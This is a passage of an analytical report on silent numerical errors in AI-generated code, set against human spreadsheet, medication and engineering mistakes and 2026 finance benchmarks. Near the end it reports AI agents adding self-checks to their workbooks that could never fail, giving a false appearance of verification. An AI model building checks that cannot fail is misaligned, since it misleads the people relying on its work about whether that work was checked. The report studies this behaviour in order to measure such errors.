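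Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* describes how, during a market crash in October 2025, an attacker repeatedly used very short loans to borrow the underpriced tokens and sell them elsewhere for more. The November failure followed the hack of another platform, Balancer. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that a single token was wrongly valued at about $5.8 billion and that an attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds. Rekt claims that the same multiplication by the ether price was missing in both November and February. But Rekt also describes a rate near 1 becoming 1.65 million in November, which a missing dollar price could not cause.

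The incident at Ribbon Finance, by then part of the company Aevo, is closer to the February case. Blockchain programs usually store amounts as whole numbers and keep the position of the decimal point separately. With 8 decimal places, 1 is stored as 100,000,000, and with 18 it is stored as a 1 followed by 18 zeros. Code that confuses the two is wrong by a factor of ten billion. According to the security company Halborn, an upgrade moved Ribbon's oracle to 18 places while some older assets still used 8.

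But the same upgrade also let anyone set the prices at which newly created options would pay out. Rekt's *Aevo* describes an attacker who took control of the price feeds and entered arbitrary values. Someone who can choose the price may not need a decimal error, so it is hard to say how much of the $2.7 million was due to the mismatch. Neither account mentions AI.

*Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the attacker in August 2026 spent $7 million pushing up the price of a token called MAMO, then borrowed against it. The attack did not depend on a calculation error, since even an accurate price feed would have reported the inflated price.

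Of Moonwell's four incidents, only the February one involved a known formula error, and it is also the only one with a known link to AI. Four incidents are far too few to tell whether AI made such errors more likely. They show that a DeFi platform can lose as much or more from bad prices without any reported AI involvement.

### Why cases elsewhere are harder to trace

Few organisations leave as much public evidence as Moonwell. Anyone can read its code, the commits list an AI model as co-author, and the blockchain records every liquidation. A hospital's dosing script or a bank's valuation spreadsheet is usually private. Someone who copies a formula from a chatbot into a spreadsheet leaves no record of the model's involvement, and a year later may not remember where the formula came from.

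An investigation can also find the faulty formula without establishing who or what wrote it. If a patient receives too much of a drug because a program treated a weight in pounds as kilograms, the hospital can correct the program without asking whether a model wrote it. Firms also have reasons not to publicise such mistakes. Where rules require them to report harm, a report about a wrong dose or a trading loss need not include how the code was written.

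Harm from a wrong number may take a long time to appear, or nobody may trace it to the number. Moonwell's borrowers lost their collateral at once, but if a program overestimates a patient's kidney function, the patient may become drowsy from too much gabapentin, and a clinician may blame age or another drug. A beam designed for too small a load can stand for years if the full load never arrives. A lack of public cases from hospitals, banks or engineering firms would therefore be weak evidence that their AI-generated code is sound.

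Incident databases inherit these gaps. The OECD's incident monitor lists news articles about each AI incident it records. Its entry on Moonwell, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, counts the case because an AI system reportedly co-authored the faulty code and the financial harm had already occurred. The entry acknowledges that a human developer could have made the same mistake. This explanation is marked as AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

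By this reasoning, the same missing multiplication would not count as an AI incident if the programmer had deleted the co-author line. The database's entries help readers find the underlying reports, but their number mostly reflects how often someone recorded the use of AI and a journalist then wrote about it.

### What developers' records count

Code histories provide evidence that does not depend on news reports. For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They found 914 candidates, of which 230 were genuine fixes after they removed duplicates, inaccessible commits and commits whose messages did not clearly attribute the bug to AI-written code.

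They added two other sources. They selected 299 ChatGPT conversations, shared by developers on GitHub, in which the model apologised or conceded a mistake, and found 453 exchanges in them about a visible fault in the code. They also interviewed 17 practitioners and 3 researchers who used AI coding tools, and labelled 185 passages from the interviews. They classified the problems from all the sources into 87 types.

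Wrong numbers are rare in the classification. One type, "arithmetic/computation error", has eight instances, less than 1% of the 868 fixes, exchanges and passages. Seven come from commits, one from a conversation and none from the interviews. Calls to functions or attributes that do not exist have nearly 70 instances. The classification has no separate type for unit, scale-factor or aggregation errors.

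Some faults that produced wrong numbers are probably counted in other categories. A query that counts loans twice could go under "incorrect algorithm", which has 71 instances, and a price feed with the wrong source could go under "wrong parameters", which has 32. The published counts do not separate faults that produced believable numbers from those that broke a web page, so eight is not an upper limit, even within this collection.

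The larger problem is that a fault enters the collection only if someone notices it and then either blames an AI tool in a commit message or gets an apology from ChatGPT. If Moonwell's developers had repaired their feed with a commit labelled "correct cbETH price", the search would have missed the fault. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such fixes. They also examined 30 conversations in which the model had not apologised and found relevant problems in two, but this checks only for complaints that lacked an apology and cannot reveal a wrong total that neither the developer nor the model questioned.

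Mistakes in the overall algorithm were much more common in conversations (54) than in commits (7), and the researchers suggest that developers seldom save code whose logic is visibly wrong. Arithmetic errors showed the opposite pattern, with one in conversations and seven in commits. This would be expected if developers tend not to notice arithmetic errors until the code is in use, but eight cases are too few to be strong evidence.

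Nineteen of the 20 interview participants said AI tools violate the intended meaning of code or produce subtle bugs that are hard to find by reading it. Three participants who worked in specialised fields, including hospitals, said AI often had difficulty giving correct output there, which they blamed on a lack of training data. The interviews show widespread worry about hidden faults, but none of the labelled passages concerned an arithmetic error, such as a miscalculated dose.

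To estimate a rate, researchers could start with commits that name an AI co-author, follow them for several years and count how many later needed a numerical correction. A collection of fixes cannot give this rate because it does not include the total number of commits. The study would still miss errors that nobody found and code from people who turn off the co-author line.

### What surveys can and cannot measure

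Surveys can cover errors that never became public. Macabacus, which sells Microsoft 365 software to finance teams, published one in September 2026. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had.

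Of the 62%, 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed". These respondents, about 29% of the full sample, reported a suspicion. Someone who knows of no error but distrusts AI or the firm's checks could reasonably choose this answer. The rest of the 62%, about 33% of the full sample, may have had a particular error in mind.

Randall's headline goes beyond the result in two ways. The respondents were individuals, several of whom may work for the same firm, and the recipient could have been a colleague instead of a client. An "AI-generated error" could also be something other than a wrong number produced by code, such as a misdescribed company on a slide, because respondents used AI for presentations as well as financial models.

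Macabacus sent the survey to its 75,000 users and analysed conversations with hundreds of clients and prospects. Randall does not give the number of replies. People who have had trouble with AI may have been more likely to answer, and users of one company's software may not resemble the rest of the industry. Macabacus also stands to gain if firms decide they need checks built into their software. When asked what would increase their confidence, 25% of respondents chose such checks.

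About 85% of respondents said they spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, so most of the suspected errors probably got past some form of review. Among junior staff, 43% said AI had increased their confidence in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff. Randall worries that the juniors' greater confidence lets errors through, since they often produce the work, but the difference could equally mean that the senior reviewers are suitably wary.

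Surveys of software teams mostly capture visible failures rather than silent errors. The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, and 81% reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, also reports their estimate that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before the team fully understands it. Such code could contain silent errors, but outages are almost always noticed, and Undo did not count wrong numbers separately. Undo also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells a product meant to address the problem it measured.

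Even an unbiased survey of this kind would not give an error rate, because it asks whether something happened at least once. Suppose each piece of work has the same chance p of containing an undetected error, and a person sends out n pieces a year. If the errors are independent, then:

share of people with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this share to be 62%, the error rate p must be about 18% if everyone sends 5 pieces a year, 1.9% if they send 50, and 0.19% if they send 500. The same survey answer therefore fits error rates that differ by a factor of more than 90.

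## Records of human error in spreadsheets, doses and engineering

People confused units, made tenfold errors and added up the wrong rows long before language models wrote code. Researchers have inspected thousands of formulas and prescriptions, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and counted the correct ones too, so they could calculate error rates. The surveys and incident reports on AI-generated code do not provide such rates. Accident investigators have also reconstructed how particular errors arose and which warnings people missed.

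### Spreadsheet failures that became public

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has kept a public list of spreadsheet disasters for two decades. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) sorted 121 of these cases, from 1995 to 2026, into twelve categories. They used ChatGPT to draft a first grouping, then reviewed each case by hand. They report starting with 129 cases and setting ten aside, which would leave 119 rather than 121, but the difference hardly affects the pattern.

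Formula and logic errors account for 35 cases, data-entry slips for 19, and mistakes in moving or rearranging data for 17. Another 32 cases need not involve a wrong number, such as a file whose hidden rows expose personal details. The 35 formula and logic errors most closely resemble errors in AI-generated code, because they include double counting, ranges that leave out rows, and sums used in place of counts. Data-entry slips would still occur if AI wrote the formulas, since a correct formula gives a wrong answer when someone types in a wrong value. In 1995, for example, an accountant at the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain and changed the estimated payout to investors by $2.6 billion.

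Thorne and Collins describe how errors were discovered in several of their cases, though they do not count the ways errors came to light. In 2026, California gave Sutter County about $105 million for education instead of the $25 million it was due, because a row had shifted in the spreadsheet that distributed the funds. The county noticed the excess and returned it. The cryptocurrency company Crypto.com paid a customer A$10.5 million after someone typed an account number into the payment field, and for seven months nobody compared the payment with the refund the customer was due. An error in the ventilation design for a children's hospital in Edinburgh remained in a spreadsheet for eight years, until inspectors judged the finished building unsafe to open.

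In the Sutter and Crypto.com cases, the correct amount was available outside the spreadsheet, but the error went undetected until someone checked it. Thorne and Collins therefore recommend comparing results with an independent figure before acting on them. Their collection cannot show how often spreadsheets go wrong, because it leaves out errors that went unnoticed and errors that staff corrected in time.

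### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's own report attributed the loss partly to a spreadsheet formula that understated the portfolio's Value at Risk. Value at Risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. It depends on volatility, which measures how much prices or rates tend to move.

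To measure a movement, the model compared an old rate with a new one. The modeller meant to divide the difference by the average of the two:

relative change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

relative change = (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation divides the change by the average of the two rates, which gives 10 / 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by their sum instead, which gives 10 / 210, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the formula halves every change and therefore the volatility calculated from those changes.

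As a simplified example, suppose a $1 billion portfolio has a daily volatility of 2%, or $20 million, and normally distributed gains and losses. Its risk figure, the loss it should exceed on one day in 20, is 1.645 × $20 million, or about $33 million. With the halved volatility, the figure is about $16 million. Both would look reasonable in a risk report and pass a check for negative or absurdly large values.

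Thorne and Collins add that, according to the bank's inquiry, staff approved the model under pressure, ran it by copying and pasting data by hand, and had too few resources to maintain it. The $6 billion in losses came from the trades themselves, not the formula. A low risk figure can make such trades look acceptable, but nobody can say how much the bank would have saved with the right divisor.

### The countries missing from Reinhart and Rogoff's average

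A 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported much slower growth in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of annual output. Governments cited it in support of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, later obtained the spreadsheet and checked it with his colleagues Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. The averaging formula left out five of the 20 countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

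This is the simplest form of aggregation error. Readers of the published article saw only the result, so they needed the original file to find the error.

The spreadsheet error had a smaller effect than its reputation suggests. Herndon, Ash and Pollin calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% a year, where Reinhart and Rogoff had reported −0.1%. The missing rows accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of this gap. Most of the rest came from disputed choices about which years to include and how much weight to give each country. No formula check could have settled those disputes, because on those points the spreadsheet calculated what Reinhart and Rogoff intended.

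### How often spreadsheets are wrong

The cell error rate is the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and gives an average rate of 3.9%. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. Four large collections of industrial code inspections found 1.9 to 3.7 errors per 100 lines.

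Even a low cell error rate can make errors likely when a final total depends on many cells. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one follows the same formula as the survey answers above, with the cell error rate as p and the number of cells as n. At Panko's average of 3.9%, the chance is 63% for a total that depends on 25 cells and 98% for one that depends on 100. At 1%, the chances are 22% and 63%. Panko finds this consistent with the results of intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. Each inspection took several days, and the inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets.

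Less thorough audits find fewer errors. An earlier review by Panko, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), covers seven sets of audits that found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of the older auditors used methods unlikely to catch most errors. The more recent auditors generally used better methods and found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. The percentage therefore depends as much on the auditors as on the spreadsheets, and it is always a minimum because inspectors miss errors too.

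The same problem affects the lowest of the well-known estimates. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) quotes an average of 5.2% from Panko's earlier work on such spreadsheets. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that the auditors of the 50 spreadsheets spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each. They also had no access to the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they sometimes accepted suspicious formulas that might have been intentional.

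An auditor who counts every affected cell will report a much higher error rate than one who counts only the original mistakes. In the same 50 spreadsheets, one mistake affected about ten cells on average, since people copy formulas across rows and columns.

For a second study, Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the person who had built the file. Nine files had no errors. The other 16 had 117, and the researchers corrected each to see how much the result changed:

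| Change in the result after correction | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| Between 10% and 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| Not measurable as a percentage, because the original value was zero | 4 |

Many of the 47 harmless errors were references to a wrong cell that happened to hold the same value as the right one. These formulas would give wrong results as soon as the two values differed, just as a query that joins loans to payments would once a loan received a second payment. The largest error in the sample changed a result by more than $100 million.

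The sample probably makes spreadsheets look more accurate than they generally are, because the developers volunteered and the researchers asked them for files they understood well. Even so, it shows why the chance of at least one error is a poor guide to the chance of a seriously wrong total. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two heads of spreadsheet auditing firms gave Panko information suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". This estimate comes from interviews, and the firms' clients may not be typical, but it is far below 94%.

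### Leaving out a factor

Panko's experiments also show what kinds of mistakes people make. In one, 45% of the mistakes were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions. In another, omissions made up 53%, largely because of how the researchers worded the task.

Participants had to work out the cost of building two walls. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on each wall, so the labour for one wall is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. In almost all the omissions, participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours in a day, which gives 24, 16 or 6 hours respectively.

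These are scale-factor errors, and the first two look believable. The spreadsheet multiplies the numbers it includes correctly, so a reviewer has to check the instructions to notice that one is missing. The scaffold script made the same error when it left out the safety factor of four.

### How a dose becomes ten times too large

Hospitals calculate many children's doses from weight or body surface area, so a child's prescription often requires arithmetic that an adult's does not. Suppose a child weighs 10 kg and needs 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 5 mg. The drug comes as a liquid with 10 mg in each millilitre, so the correct amount is 0.5 mL. Several small mistakes lead to an overdose:

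| Mistake | Dose given | Times the correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse misses the decimal point and gives 5 mL | 50 mg | 10 |
| A nurse reads "5 mg" as "5 mL" | 50 mg | 10 |
| A doctor enters the weight in pounds, 22, as kilograms | 11 mg | 2.2 |
| The pharmacy supplies a liquid of 100 mg/mL and the nurse still gives 0.5 mL | 50 mg | 10 |

Confusing milligrams with millilitres multiplies the dose by the strength of the liquid, so the error is tenfold here only because the liquid contains 10 mg/mL. At 2 mg/mL, the same confusion would double the dose.

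*Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* (Yewale and Dharmapalan, 2012) gives real examples of confused concentrations. Adrenaline comes in two strengths, 1:1,000 (1 mg/mL) and 1:10,000 (0.1 mg/mL). The dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram, given as 0.01 mL per kilogram of the stronger solution into a muscle or 0.1 mL per kilogram of the weaker one into a vein. Injecting the larger volume of the stronger solution gives ten times the intended dose, which can be fatal. Parents can make a similar mistake at home, because paracetamol drops can be five times as concentrated as the syrup.

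Arithmetic is often the easier part of a calculation. Wennberg-Capellades, Fuster-Linares and colleagues (2022), in *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?*, analysed 863 exam exercises by students in Spain. The students got the mathematical operation wrong in 7.8% of the exercises where the researchers could assess it. They got unit equivalences wrong in 109 of the 289 exercises that depended on them (37.7%), and all but two of those 109 ended in a wrong answer. A computer would have prevented most of the arithmetic errors, but it would still have multiplied by a wrong conversion factor if given one.

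### Medication errors that researchers measured

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) provide the newest pooled estimates in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*. They combined 61 studies from 29 countries or regions, excluding any that relied only on staff reporting their own errors. In most of these studies, researchers examined records or watched nurses at work. On average, 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administrations (occasions when someone gives a drug) contained an error, and 54% of the children experienced at least one.

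These percentages cover every kind of medication error, including omitted doses and incomplete prescriptions, so they are not rates of miscalculation. The share of prescriptions with errors was 1.5% in a Malaysian study and 65.6% in an Indian one. The studies' definitions, wards and methods vary so much that the average of 28% is unlikely to describe any particular hospital.

*Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues, 2019) examines 1,762 chemotherapy orders for children at a hospital in Mexico City. Doctors had based most of the doses on body surface area. The researchers recalculated the doses and counted one as wrong if it differed from their result by more than 10%. By this standard, 269 orders (15.3%) had a wrong dose, with 152 too low and 117 too high.

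Most of the errors were small. About 63% of the overdoses were between 10% and 25% too high, and only 11% were more than 50% too high. The largest, an order for the drug daunorubicin, was 8.5 times the correct dose because a doctor had left out a decimal point. Two common causes were carelessly rounding the body surface area and using the full dose for babies who needed a reduced one. A doctor who ordered the full dose for a baby may have multiplied correctly but applied the wrong rule.

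Counting errors of all types, the researchers found 298 faulty orders, and staff intercepted only 11 of them (3.7%) before they reached a child. Nurses and an outside pharmacy copied each order several times before anyone gave the drug, but a person can copy a wrong dose accurately without recalculating it. Harmful reactions followed 25 of the faulty orders, and errors may have contributed to two deaths.

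This was one hospital with handwritten orders, and electronic prescribing can remove some of these errors. Modern infusion pumps can also compare a dose with preset limits, though a 15% overdose might well fall within them.

### What voluntary reports can show

The best-known figure for tenfold medication errors comes from incidents reported by hospital staff. Ross and colleagues, cited by Wennberg-Capellades and colleagues, found that 8% of reported medication incidents at a children's teaching hospital involved a tenfold error. That percentage leaves out correct doses, so it is far from the chance that a child receives ten times too much.

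Staff can report only the errors they notice. In the Mexican study, where researchers recalculated the orders, none of the 269 wrong doses was ten or more times too high. The two hospitals differ in too many ways to compare directly, but we would expect this contrast if people tend to notice and report large errors and overlook small ones.

*Medication Errors in Pediatrics* (D'Errico, Zanon et al., 2022) cites data from a US reporting programme showing a higher rate of medication errors in children (31%) than in adults (13%). These percentages cannot be rates per dose, because voluntary reports do not show how many doses hospitals gave without error. The review also cites published studies that found errors in 5% to 27% of children's medication orders, which is a more useful measure of how often errors occur.

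Press reports are even more selective, because journalists rarely write about harmless overdoses. Yewale and Dharmapalan cite a review of British press coverage that found 81 incidents over eight years and at least 29 deaths. That proportion of deadly incidents is a poor guide to medication errors in general, but the review shows that a wrong dose, the most frequent type of error it found, can be fatal.

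### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost contact with its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as the spacecraft was entering orbit. The agency's investigation board reported in November that the root cause was a unit error in ground software.

The spacecraft used spinning wheels to stay pointed in the right direction. Its solar panel stuck out on one side, so sunlight pushed on the spacecraft unevenly, and the wheels had to spin faster to compensate. Small thrusters fired occasionally so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path, and the navigators needed to know by how much.

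A program from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) in pound-force seconds. The specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators' software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory processed the figures as if they were in those units. One pound-force second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so a firing with an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds was entered as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

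Both units measure impulse, so a dimensional check would not have detected the error. Each nudge was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and the errors accumulated over the nine-month flight.

For the first four months, other faults in the thruster files made them unusable, so the navigators relied on emails from the contractor. When they began using the corrected files in April, they noticed a discrepancy within about a week. It was hard to confirm because the thrusters pushed mostly sideways as seen from Earth, and radio tracking is best at measuring motion towards or away from Earth. The team discussed the problem in emails instead of filing a formal report, which would have obliged someone to resolve it.

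The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars. A week before arrival, after the last course correction, their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before the engine fired, better data put the altitude as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km or more. The team had considered another correction but did not make one. Later analysis showed the true altitude was about 57 km.

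The board also found no sign that anyone had tested the thruster software end to end. Testing it on a single firing with a known impulse would have exposed the 4.45-fold error, provided the expected answer was in newton-seconds and was obtained independently of the software.

### The Gimli Glider

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet. The pilots glided it to a former air base in Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people on board survived. A Canadian board of inquiry led by Judge George Lockwood traced the fuel shortage to an incorrect conversion factor.

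The aircraft's fuel gauges were not working, so staff in Montreal measured the fuel depth in the tanks with dripsticks and converted the readings to 7,682 litres. The flight needed 22,300 kg. To convert litres to kilograms, they needed to multiply by the fuel's density, about 0.803 kg per litre, but they used 1.77, the density in pounds per litre. Air Canada's older aircraft measured fuel in pounds, and the 767 was its first type to use kilograms.

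| Step | Calculation with 1.77 | Calculation with 0.803 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 13,597 "kg" | 6,169 kg |
| Fuel still needed | 8,703 "kg" | 16,131 kg |
| Litres to add | 4,917 | 20,089 |

The aircraft left Montreal with about 12,600 litres of fuel, or 10,100 kg, which was 45% of what it needed. The density staff used was wrong by a factor of 2.2, but they added only about a quarter of the correct amount because they used that density twice. They first used it to calculate the weight of the fuel in the tanks, which gave too high a figure, and then to convert the shortfall back into litres.

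The figure of 1.77 could have revealed the error, because jet fuel floats on water and a density of 1.77 kg per litre would make it much heavier than water. But the figure was familiar from the older aircraft, and it came without a clear unit.

The crew had the fuel measured again in Ottawa but used the same wrong factor, so the result agreed with the one from Montreal. Because the gauges were out, the pilots had typed 22,300 kg into the flight computer, which subtracted the fuel that the engines burned from a starting figure containing the same error. When low-pressure warnings came on, the pilots at first suspected a faulty pump, because the computer still showed plenty of fuel.

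Lockwood also criticised the airline's organisation. The 767 should not have flown with its fuel gauges blank, but confusion over the maintenance records led the captain to believe it was allowed to. On older aircraft, a flight engineer had calculated the fuel load. The 767 had no flight engineer, and Air Canada had not made clear who should do the calculation.

### What carries over to AI-generated code

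The mechanisms of human error are the part of this record that applies most directly to AI-generated code. In the Mars and Montreal cases, one group passed a number to another without its unit, and AI-generated code can lose a unit in the same way when it reads a column headed only "weight". Models can also copy a range that stops five rows short or omit a factor that appears only in the instructions. Thorne and Collins expect AI to produce these ordinary errors as well as prevent some, and suggest it may reduce typing slips in particular.

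The human error rates are much less transferable. The average of 3.9% of cells with errors comes from people working alone on laboratory tasks, and a current model could do far better or, on an unfamiliar type of problem, far worse. Some of the causes are also specific to people. Panko cites a handbook in which moderately high stress multiplies a skilled worker's error rate by five on tasks that require judgement. Time pressure was the reason developers most often gave Powell and colleagues for poor spreadsheets. A model does not work faster because a deadline is near, although its user may rush the checking.

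Even if a person and a model made errors at the same average rate, the errors could be distributed differently. Suppose a company needs 1,000 spreadsheets and each has a 1% chance of a certain error. If 1,000 people build them independently, about ten will be wrong. If a model writes one formula and the company copies it into every file, there is a 99% chance that none will be wrong and a 1% chance that all will be. The expected number of wrong spreadsheets is ten in both cases.

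A spot check is also more likely to find an error that is repeated in every file. An inspector who fully checks 20 of the independently built spreadsheets has only an 18% chance of finding a faulty one. If the copied formula is wrong, the inspector can find the error in the first file, provided there is a reliable reference value to compare against. Asking the same model to write the formula again may not provide that value. GPT-5's five wrong repairs for a single bug tended to resemble one another, much as the second fuel calculation in Ottawa repeated the first.

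Human errors can also be systematic, because people copy formulas, share training and pass on conversion factors. The thruster program for the Mars Climate Orbiter, written without AI, repeated its error at every firing. AI-generated errors differ in scale, because the same model may write code for thousands of organisations that have never been in contact.

People sometimes doubt their results. The Mars navigators knew that their numbers did not fit, and some of the developers whom Powell and colleagues interviewed already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right". A finished formula from a model looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and the user may have no colleague to ask how sure they were. But human doubt was never a dependable safeguard. Panko found that spreadsheet developers are usually far too confident in their work, and the Mars navigators did not get the error fixed despite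 their doubts.

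## Controlled tests in finance

Human error rates are a poor guide to the error rates of AI models, so researchers need to test the models directly. In a controlled test, they compare a model's result with a reference value, which exposes a wrong number even if it looks reasonable. Incident reports and surveys can miss such errors. The finance tests of 2026 cover spreadsheets, database queries and company accounts. Models changed quickly during the year, so a score from March may not reflect the performance of models available in December.

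### Completing an existing spreadsheet

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) has 321 tasks that draw on company accounts and filings. Finance professionals built complete workbooks, then removed parts of them or planted errors. In 100 of the tasks, an agent has to fill the gaps in a large financial model. These tasks average 15 sheets and 1,160 cells to change. The others involve simpler templates, repairs and charts. Agents had up to 50 steps to inspect the sheets and run code.

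The benchmark scores the spreadsheets in two ways. The cell score is the share of cells needing a change that end up with the right value. The task score counts a workbook as correct only if every cell matches the reference, including cells the agent should have left alone. On the large financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results of the eight AI models tested, all from early 2026 or before. It got 89.7% of the cells right but only 34% of the workbooks.

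These two scores imply that the faulty workbooks had about 84% of their cells right on average. Someone who checked a handful of cells in one of them could easily find nothing wrong.

The scoring does not depend on whether a wrong figure looks plausible. In one repair task, a financial model of the car-service chain Monro contained several double counts. Opus 4.6 identified three and fixed two, but left the third, in which the balance sheet listed the same leases as both short-term and long-term debt. As a result, one cell showed 1,259 instead of 1,094. A 15% error would be hard to notice on a balance sheet, but the comparison with the reference marks the cell as wrong. Most of the repairs were correct, so the workbook had a cell score of 89.7%, but the task counted as failed.

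### Sensible formulas that point at the wrong rows

The agent did much worse on a model of a bank's finances, where it had to fill six groups of empty cells. One group was for book value per share, which is shareholders' equity divided by the number of shares. Opus 4.6 could define this term and the others it needed.

It then had to turn each definition into cell references. For book value per share, it divided row 26 by row 32. It had not checked how similar rows in the workbook calculated their values, and its references did not match the layout. A formula can divide one row by another without raising an error even if the second row holds something other than the number of shares.

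The six groups contained 73 cells, so each wrong reference could spoil about a dozen of them. The agent also filled some cells that should have stayed empty. Other formulas relied on those cells being zero, and one of those formulas returned an error message instead of 0.0236. Of the 73 cells, 3 were right, or about 4%.

Apart from that error message, little in the formulas would have warned a reviewer. A reviewer who compared them with a textbook would have approved nearly all of them. Finding the fault would have meant tracing the references back to the row labels. People make this mistake too, as the wrong-cell references in Powell and colleagues' audits show.

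In a less clear-cut case, Opus 4.6 had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio in a workbook on Procter & Gamble. It copied the numerator from a neighbouring ratio, which added short-term and long-term borrowing, and got 0.459. The reference answer used only long-term borrowing and was 0.227. Both figures are believable, and many analysts include short-term debt in this ratio, so the agent's figure is wrong only under the definition that the benchmark's experts chose.

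### Building a spreadsheet from scratch

Filling gaps is easier in one respect, because someone has already designed the workbook. In October 2026, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues released a harder test, MBABench-2.0 (*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*). Each of its 101 tasks gives the agent inputs, instructions and questions, but the agent has to design the financial model itself. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The researchers tested more than 20 agents, each combining one of eight AI models with a product such as a coding tool or an Excel add-in.

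The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and meet nearly all of up to 125 other criteria, some of them about layout, such as whether numbers line up on the right. Some of the 84% that failed may therefore have contained no wrong numbers.

Accuracy alone is a better measure of silent errors. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. A task could have over a hundred questions, and one wrong answer meant failing it.

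In one such task, an AI agent works out a company's finances on each of 3,653 days, then produces a valuation and answers 130 questions. The steps are simple, but there are many chances to get a believable wrong number. For example, a cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but dividing the annual cost by 12 gives $3,042 for both. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. When asked how much cash had moved through the share capital accounts, seven others gave the balance of those accounts, $933.6 million, instead of the correct answer, $26.4 million.

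Poeltl and colleagues sorted all the attempts with wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
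| Faulty implementation | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

A user would notice blank answer cells immediately. The other causes can all produce a complete workbook with believable totals.

The mix of causes also differed between stronger and weaker models. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of the inaccurate attempts, and faults in building or delivering the workbook for 13%. Among the other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents failed less often, but a larger share of their failures came from causes that leave a workbook looking finished. This fits the earlier concern that a check could miss a larger share of a better model's errors, even though the model makes fewer of them.

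Agents also added checks to their workbooks, but some could not fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those five values, which is always true of an average. In another task, Grok 4.6 built a master flag that showed "OK" unless a check returned the word "FAIL". The flag could therefore still show "OK" when a check had broken and returned an error message.

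### Queries that run and return the wrong total

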